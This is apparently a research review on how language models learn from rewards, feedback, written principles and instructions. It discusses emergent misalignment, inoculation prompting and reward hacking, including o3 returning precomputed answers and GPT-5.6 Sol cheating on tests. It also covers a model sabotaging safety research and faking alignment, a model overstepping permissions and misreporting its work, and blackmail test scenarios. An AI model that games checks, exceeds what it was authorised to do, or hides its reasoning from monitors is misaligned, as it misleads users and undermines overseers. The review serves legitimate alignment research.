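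Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama models too, which would mean that memorised problems don't fully explain the gains. They also calculate that the limit on updates is too weak to teach the model anything directly, though it makes the model's answers less varied. But their experiments also relied mainly on MATH-500, and they cite other researchers who found that random rewards helped inconsistently and sometimes did harm.

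A simpler objection, from Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, is that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a standard prompt containing examples. Shao and colleagues, who wrote *Spurious Rewards*, found in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding irrelevant text to the prompt improved Qwen's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. In 2026 they revised the summary of *Spurious Rewards* to say that gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in ability.

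Correct rewards can do more than bring out familiar answers. On the new arithmetic problems, Qwen trained with them did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Wu and colleagues think it learned to combine single steps, which it could already do well, into longer calculations. But rewards can also raise scores without improving reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) rewarded models for solving two kinds of puzzle, scheduling activities and finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. Scores rose, often because training had reinforced shortcuts.

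The mathematical results don't transfer directly to learning what people want. A random reward can improve a maths score if the model already tends towards the right answers, but it couldn't teach the model which of two households likes its cups in the cupboard.

### Whether reward models judge the instruction

If feedback selects among things a model already represents, it may select the wrong one. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) examined whether reward models learn to judge how well an answer follows an instruction. They trained the models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, in 69 combinations.

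A reward model built from LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming instructions picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. At first, it seemed to have learned a general idea of following instructions.

Clymer and colleagues then wrote cases in which the better-sounding answer disobeyed the instruction. One simplified example is an instruction to name a barking animal without using capital letters, along with a note that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher in such cases. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction explicitly called for inaccurate ones, and their scores reflected common human misconceptions.

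As with the owner's praise, the human choices fit both explanations, because in ordinary training examples the answer that follows the instruction also resembles a helpful person's writing online. Across all the tests, the LLaMA-30B reward model agreed 70% of the time with a simple rule that picked whichever answer was more predictable to the pretrained model. The reward model picked the answer that followed the instruction only 66% of the time. Larger models did no better, on average, on the tests designed to expose such mistakes.

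A model might still contain a concept of following instructions that doesn't control its scores. Clymer and colleagues looked for one in the network's internal activity, and the best method did better on average than ordinary training. But on 6 of the 15 hardest tests it was close to random guessing or worse. These were 2023 models, and the method may have missed a concept that was there. The result is still good evidence that ordinary feedback doesn't automatically teach a model to score responses by whether they follow the instruction.

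Some reward models choose between answers almost as well without seeing the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score solutions to mathematical problems. When such a model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four sets of problems was 66.5%, compared with 64.4% without selection. When the researchers removed the question and gave the model only the solutions, accuracy was 66.1%.

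Changing the numbers in the question disturbed the scores much more than deleting the question. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models check for consistency rather than work out whether the solution answers the question. A less worrying explanation for part of this is that a worked solution often repeats the important numbers, so deleting the question removes little information, while changing its numbers creates an obvious contradiction. The models did use the question when it conflicted with the solution.

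In a harder test, the prompt alone decides which answer is best. *RMGAP* (2026) uses several answers to the same request in different styles, with a prompt written to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Three reward models from the Skywork series averaged between 65 and 70 out of 100, although a careful reader of the prompt should find the task fairly easy.

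Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, provide evidence on the other side. They replaced each prompt with a wrong one, rescored the answers, and measured how far the scores fell. If a model ignored the prompt completely, its scores would not fall.

In their main experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found information in the reward-model scores that the feedback had not determined. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so they don't settle whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another. They took 1,512 answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4 and kept the 30% with the highest scores from a reward model. They did this with six reward models, and the average rating of the kept answers ranged from 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

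They then removed the differences between prompts by subtracting from each answer's score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. The ranking of answers to each prompt stayed the same, but the selected answers got worse. For the three reward models trained on comparisons, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their original scores must have contained useful information about quality across prompts. Pretraining is a plausible source, since the comparisons did not determine the differences between prompts, but they did not test where the information came from.

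### Scores and written comments

A comment such as "right answer, but I asked you not to use capitals" would rule out a wrong explanation that a score leaves open, but only if the learner can use the comment.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models can act on written feedback, using a simple task. Models received a sentence containing offensive words and a comment about it, and had to rewrite the sentence without those words. GPT-3 succeeded 1% of the time with about 350 million parameters, 1.1% with 1.3 billion, 8.7% with 6.7 billion, and 38.5% with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT did no better, at 35.6%, so the skill apparently did not come from training with human feedback.

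The researchers also turned comments into training data. A model wrote several revisions in response to a comment, a scoring function picked the one that used the comment best, and the model then trained on the chosen revisions. After this training, it no longer needed the comment. The process still used a numerical score, but only to check whether a revision had followed the comment.

Later methods rely more heavily on a model's ability to read. In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues kept the model's parameters fixed and improved its prompt. A language model read records of earlier attempts, including error messages and evaluators' remarks, wrote down what had gone wrong and proposed a better prompt. On average across their tasks, this method beat a standard form of reinforcement learning that used only scores, and it needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. The two methods also differ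 in whether they change the prompt or the network, so the written comments may not account for all of the difference in results.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method that changes the network without converting comments into numbers. The model trains on answers paired with the comments they received, and learns which kinds of answer go with which kinds of comment. After training, users ask it for the kind of answer that would receive a favourable comment. The method uses criticism as information about bad answers, while many other methods would just give those answers a low score.

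A written comment, like an instruction, is an efficient way to teach only a learner that already understands the language. Written feedback can therefore make learning much faster after pretraining, but it can't explain how a learner becomes able to use it.

### Written principles

A written principle can cover cases that nobody has judged, whereas comments usually concern a single answer. As Clymer and colleagues note, a developer could tell a model to help users unless their requests are harmful, or could give it a longer *constitution*, a document describing how it should behave. This works only if the content of the words controls the model's behaviour, which was also the issue in their tests with the $100 offer.

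In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described an early method in which a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles, then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and those comparisons replaced human judgements about harmfulness in training a reward model. People still chose the principles, but the model could apply them only because it could already read them.

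A list of rules doesn't settle what to do when a case is new or two rules conflict. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 therefore gives reasons for much of its guidance. Anthropic expects a model that understands the reasons to behave better in situations the document doesn't mention. This is reasonable, since someone told to move the cups because the cat might knock them over can work out what to do with a vase. But publishing the reasons doesn't show that they make a difference. To find out, developers would have to train similar models on the same rules with and without the reasons, then compare them in new situations.

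OpenAI and Apollo Research directly tested training on principles in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles against acting covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information the user would want. Across varied test situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

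Many of these situations differed from those in training, so the models had not just memorised particular responses. However, the trained models also reasoned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this in itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model sees no sign of a test. The training also rewarded the models for behaving as the principles required, so the experiment can't show how much the text would have achieved without rewards.

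## Language models: when the reward and the instruction disagree

To isolate the effect of an instruction, researchers have trained copies of a model to give the same answers and changed only the requests. If the copies turn out differently, the difference must come from the requests.

### Insecure code, requested and unrequested

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models further training on examples in which users wanted ordinary code and the assistant gave them code with security holes, without a warning. The trained models wrote unsafe code, but they also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and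 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised in programming.

Betley's group also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on secure programming. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour. The classroom control is especially informative because the models learned to write the same unsafe code. Betley's group suggested that hiding a security hole in a stranger's program looks malicious, while writing one for a teacher who asked for it does not. People judge actions in much the same way. A visitor who sees a household robot pour milk down the sink will think it has gone wrong, unless the owner has just said that the milk is sour.

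Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the classroom experiment with GPT-4.1. They trained seven copies and asked them eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Almost none of the answers were misaligned. They then reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, adding a remark about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate. With this wording, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One model, asked about women and men, replied that women belong in the kitchen. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same wording, so the wording alone wasn't responsible. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

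The teacher's request seems to have limited where GPT-4.1 applied the bad lesson, but not to have removed it. A learner that fully understood the request would have had no reason to insult women in front of a class.

These models learned by imitating written answers and received no rewards. The experiments therefore show how a request changes what a model learns from an example, which may differ from what it learns from rewards.

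### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a request can change what a model learns from bad examples, developers can add one on purpose. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it with a harmless pair of habits:

1. They took school maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these picked up both habits and kept them in other conversations.
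2. Before training a fresh copy, they put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example and left the answers alone.
3. After training, they removed the sentence and gave the model ordinary requests. It replied in English, often still in capitals.

A sentence about capital letters did the reverse, and the model replied in Spanish without the capitals.

Tan and colleagues then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the examples of insecure code. When they removed the sentence after training, the models showed very little emergent misalignment but still wrote insecure code, so the sentence hadn't simply stopped them from learning. Training on odd but harmless opinions, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused some broad misalignment, and the same method worked there too.

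Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the technique against reward hacking. Suppose a model has to write a program that doubles any number, and the only visible test checks that 3 gives 6. A hack would return 6 every time. The researchers trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on hacks of this kind, with an instruction to write code that passes the visible test and fails on other inputs. When tested without the instruction, the model wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than a model trained on the same hacks with no instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think the hacks still taught it how to write valid code and respond to requests.

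One explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. Training changes a model in order to make the training answers more probable. In the simplest case, the push towards an answer depends on the probability $p$ that the model already gives it:

$$\text{push} = 1 - p$$

If a model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the sentence about Spanish raises that probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05. Training then changes the model little, so little carries over into conversations without the sentence.

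This explanation fits another result from Wichers and colleagues. Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. The explanation fits the results for Qwen-2-7B less well. That model had not previously been trained to follow instructions, and none of the instructions made it hack before training, yet they still worked as inoculations. It may have begun to follow instructions during the training.

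### Meaning or association

An instruction could have this effect because the model understands it, or because its words are associated with the behaviour. Several of Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the content matters. A prompt explaining that the model's code often has a subtle error prevented most of the emergent misalignment, but a placebo with nearly the same wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not.

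They also trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained an odd marker and 6,000 secure programs whose requests didn't. The model behaved badly whenever it saw the marker. Telling the model during training that it was an evil assistant worked poorly as an inoculation. Telling it that it was evil only when the request contained an unusual marker worked well, even though the prompt never named the marker. The model apparently made some use of "only when", which is harder to explain by a link between single words and behaviour.

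Other results suggest that models learn simpler associations. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke warn that any change of prompt between training and testing can hide a habit. A model trained with a fixed but arbitrary sentence may learn to show the habit only when that sentence is present. When they varied the wording of the inoculation, more of both the wanted and the unwanted habits carried over to ordinary use. Some of the apparent success of inoculation is therefore unrelated to the instruction's meaning.

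This can't account for all of it, because the placebo failed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports similar evidence from three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the bad behaviour worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the researchers kept the inoculation prompt in place during testing. If the model had merely tied its bad behaviour to that prompt, the protection would have disappeared.

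Dubiński and colleagues found the opposite when they trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The inoculation was the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this instruction, most of the inoculated models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When tested with it, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

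Someone who understood that instruction would have done the opposite. The models seem to have reacted to the familiar words and ignored the "never". But the results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation sentence caused problems only when the test prompt was very similar to it.

The source of the training answers also matters. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly from examples that included an instruction to do so. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, later prompts that resembled or contradicted the instruction caused no misalignment. Repeating the exact instruction led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. In reinforcement learning a model also learns from its own answers, so inoculation may have fewer side effects there than in experiments based on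 imitation.

Small changes in wording can make inoculation prompting much less effective. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model to praise users' solutions to maths problems. The solutions in training were all correct, but the model learned to agree with wrong ones too. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the solution was correct reduced this habit, but telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct helped much less. Anthropic's summary of this work adds that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of the test, inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake. Inoculation can make a model less likely to agree with wrong solutions without teaching it to correct them.

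The people who developed the method disagree about why it works. The original idea was that a model told to hack is obeying when it hacks, so training doesn't teach it to disobey. In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project doubted this. This person thought the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training no longer pushes it towards the character of a cheat. Unlike the original idea, this explanation doesn't depend on the model treating the instruction as permission, only on the instruction changing how it behaves.

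### Permission to cheat

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where it could earn the reward by cheating, known as reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved more widely. It sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its trainers' aims. The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

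Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that only a cheat could pass. Their misalignment score combined an automated audit with two invented situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat without permission became clearly more misaligned. Those that learned to cheat with a prompt saying it was fine in this case scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

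They then tried to give the model the same idea before the reward training, by having it read about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model spoke well of reward hacking when questioned and defended this view in debate. After the reward training, however, it was more misaligned than models that had not read the documents. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four runs would take the top four places about once in 126 times.

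The documents had also made the model slightly more misaligned before it received any reward. Almost all of this increase came from the blackmail test, and the main result held when the researchers left that test out. The model was also quicker to learn to cheat, so cheating was presumably less surprising to it, yet the misbehaviour spread further. So permission can't work only by making the cheating itself less surprising.

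Jose and Stastny think the model already associated reward hacking with bad character, and that the documents could add a new association but not cancel this one. In a separate test, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical opinions led the model to adopt those opinions once it had learned to cheat. Having both associations would explain how a model could approve of cheating when asked and still change as if cheating were wrong.

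Other attempts to reproduce the Anthropic results have been less successful. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked with openly available models at AISI in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation had no measurable benefit in this replication. A reader pointed out that the prompt asking the model to hack had led to the most misalignment on average, but Golechha and colleagues replied that the rates were too low and uncertain to say much. If cheating causes little wider misbehaviour, it is hard to show experimentally that permission to cheat prevents it. The title of a later post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, suggests that the spread depends on how the model was trained beforehand.

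### How much depends on the instruction

The best-supported conclusion is that these language models learn different things from a reward depending on the instruction that comes with it. Some of Jose and Stastny's models earned rewards for cheating with permission, and others earned them for the same kind of cheating without permission. Only the models without permission became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague. Someone who knew only which actions had earned a reward could not have predicted this difference.

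A simpler learner can also use context. A pigeon can learn to peck when a light is green and not when it is red, without taking the light as permission. The language models' behaviour is harder to explain this way because permission affected behaviour that had been neither rewarded nor punished in training. Something must have connected cheating on a programming test with blackmail, and permission must have weakened that connection. Both effects probably come from pretraining, since people write about cheats very differently from the way they write about obedient employees.

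But context other than an instruction can also limit where a model applies what it learned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which those with fish contained poison and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Mentioning a fishing trip isn't an instruction, and the model seems to have learned only that fish go with bad behaviour. An instruction might work in the same way, as a sign of the kind of text in which certain behaviour occurs.

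None of these experiments included a model without language, so they can't show that a learner needs language to interpret a reward in context. A fair comparison would be hard to design. The simulated robot that learned a backflip, for example, couldn't express views about women or give medical advice, so its training couldn't have made it worse in these ways.

### Cheating by models in use

Developers normally want a model to follow the instruction and earn the reward, but a model can sometimes earn the reward by ignoring the instruction. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports on programming and research tasks it gave to OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. The program it submitted found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it.

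METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user intended, and o3 said "no" every time. The program that steered a boat in circles to collect points had no concept of a race, which could explain its behaviour, but that explanation doesn't work for a model that can say what the user wanted.

Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. METR tested four of them on a task, running o3 20 times with each, and found that it still planned to cheat in most runs. o3 also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the task was presented as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR thought o3 could probably tell that the situation was invented. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had tried its tasks, even though they were paid more for better scores. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used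 them.

METR detected cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks and in at least 30% of runs on another set. On the second set, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have given it the idea of cheating as well as the means. METR also suggests that its tests are more like the tasks on which developers train models to get high scores than like the conversations in which models learn to follow instructions. If so, o3 may have learned to obey users in conversation but to pursue high scores on tasks like METR's.

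A year later, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test or used a method that the task ruled out. It had been trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended mostly on how it treated the cheating:

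| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these estimates reliable. It also noted that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol has no fixed rate of cheating. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the problem, and it also admits to some cheating in its own account of the model, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

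In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model did poorly on instruction-following tests and sometimes used outside tools without asking permission.

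Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded finishing work more reliably than stopping to ask. However, OpenAI had not yet found the cause, and these news reports, which draw on a *Wall Street Journal* article, don't show whether the model misunderstood its limits or understood and ignored them.

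### What a model says about its own cheating

The evidence from o3 is better on this point. The model could identify that its plan went against the user's wishes, and it cheated anyway. Bensinger and Byrnes had this in mind when they distinguished knowing what people want from caring about it.

But o3's answers are weak evidence of what it understood when it acted. METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan, and a model can recognise cheating in a finished plan without having considered earlier whether it was cheating. The question may also have prompted the answer, since people seldom ask whether a plan is what the user intended unless they suspect it isn't. A leading question can't be the whole explanation, because on some other tasks o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. Perhaps it had misread those tasks, or saw them as games in which an unusual solution was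 fair.

Training also affects what a model says about itself. Developers reward models for disapproving of cheating, and the text models learn from is full of people disapproving of it, so a model could learn to condemn cheating without writing programs any differently. Conversely, Jose and Stastny's model approved of reward hacking in conversation but changed as if it disapproved. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, which is even easier to report than what it had understood.

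The reasoning a model writes during a task is more useful, because it comes before the action. METR designed a program to look for signs of cheating in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 earlier requests. METR then read the 15 most suspicious cases and confirmed that o3 had reasoned about cheating in each. This makes it more likely that o3 knew what it was doing, though written reasoning may also omit part of what leads to an action.

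Developers could damage this evidence by punishing a model whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. The model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating and stop writing about it, much as Victor began to steal in secret after Itard punished him. METR therefore took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of cheating.
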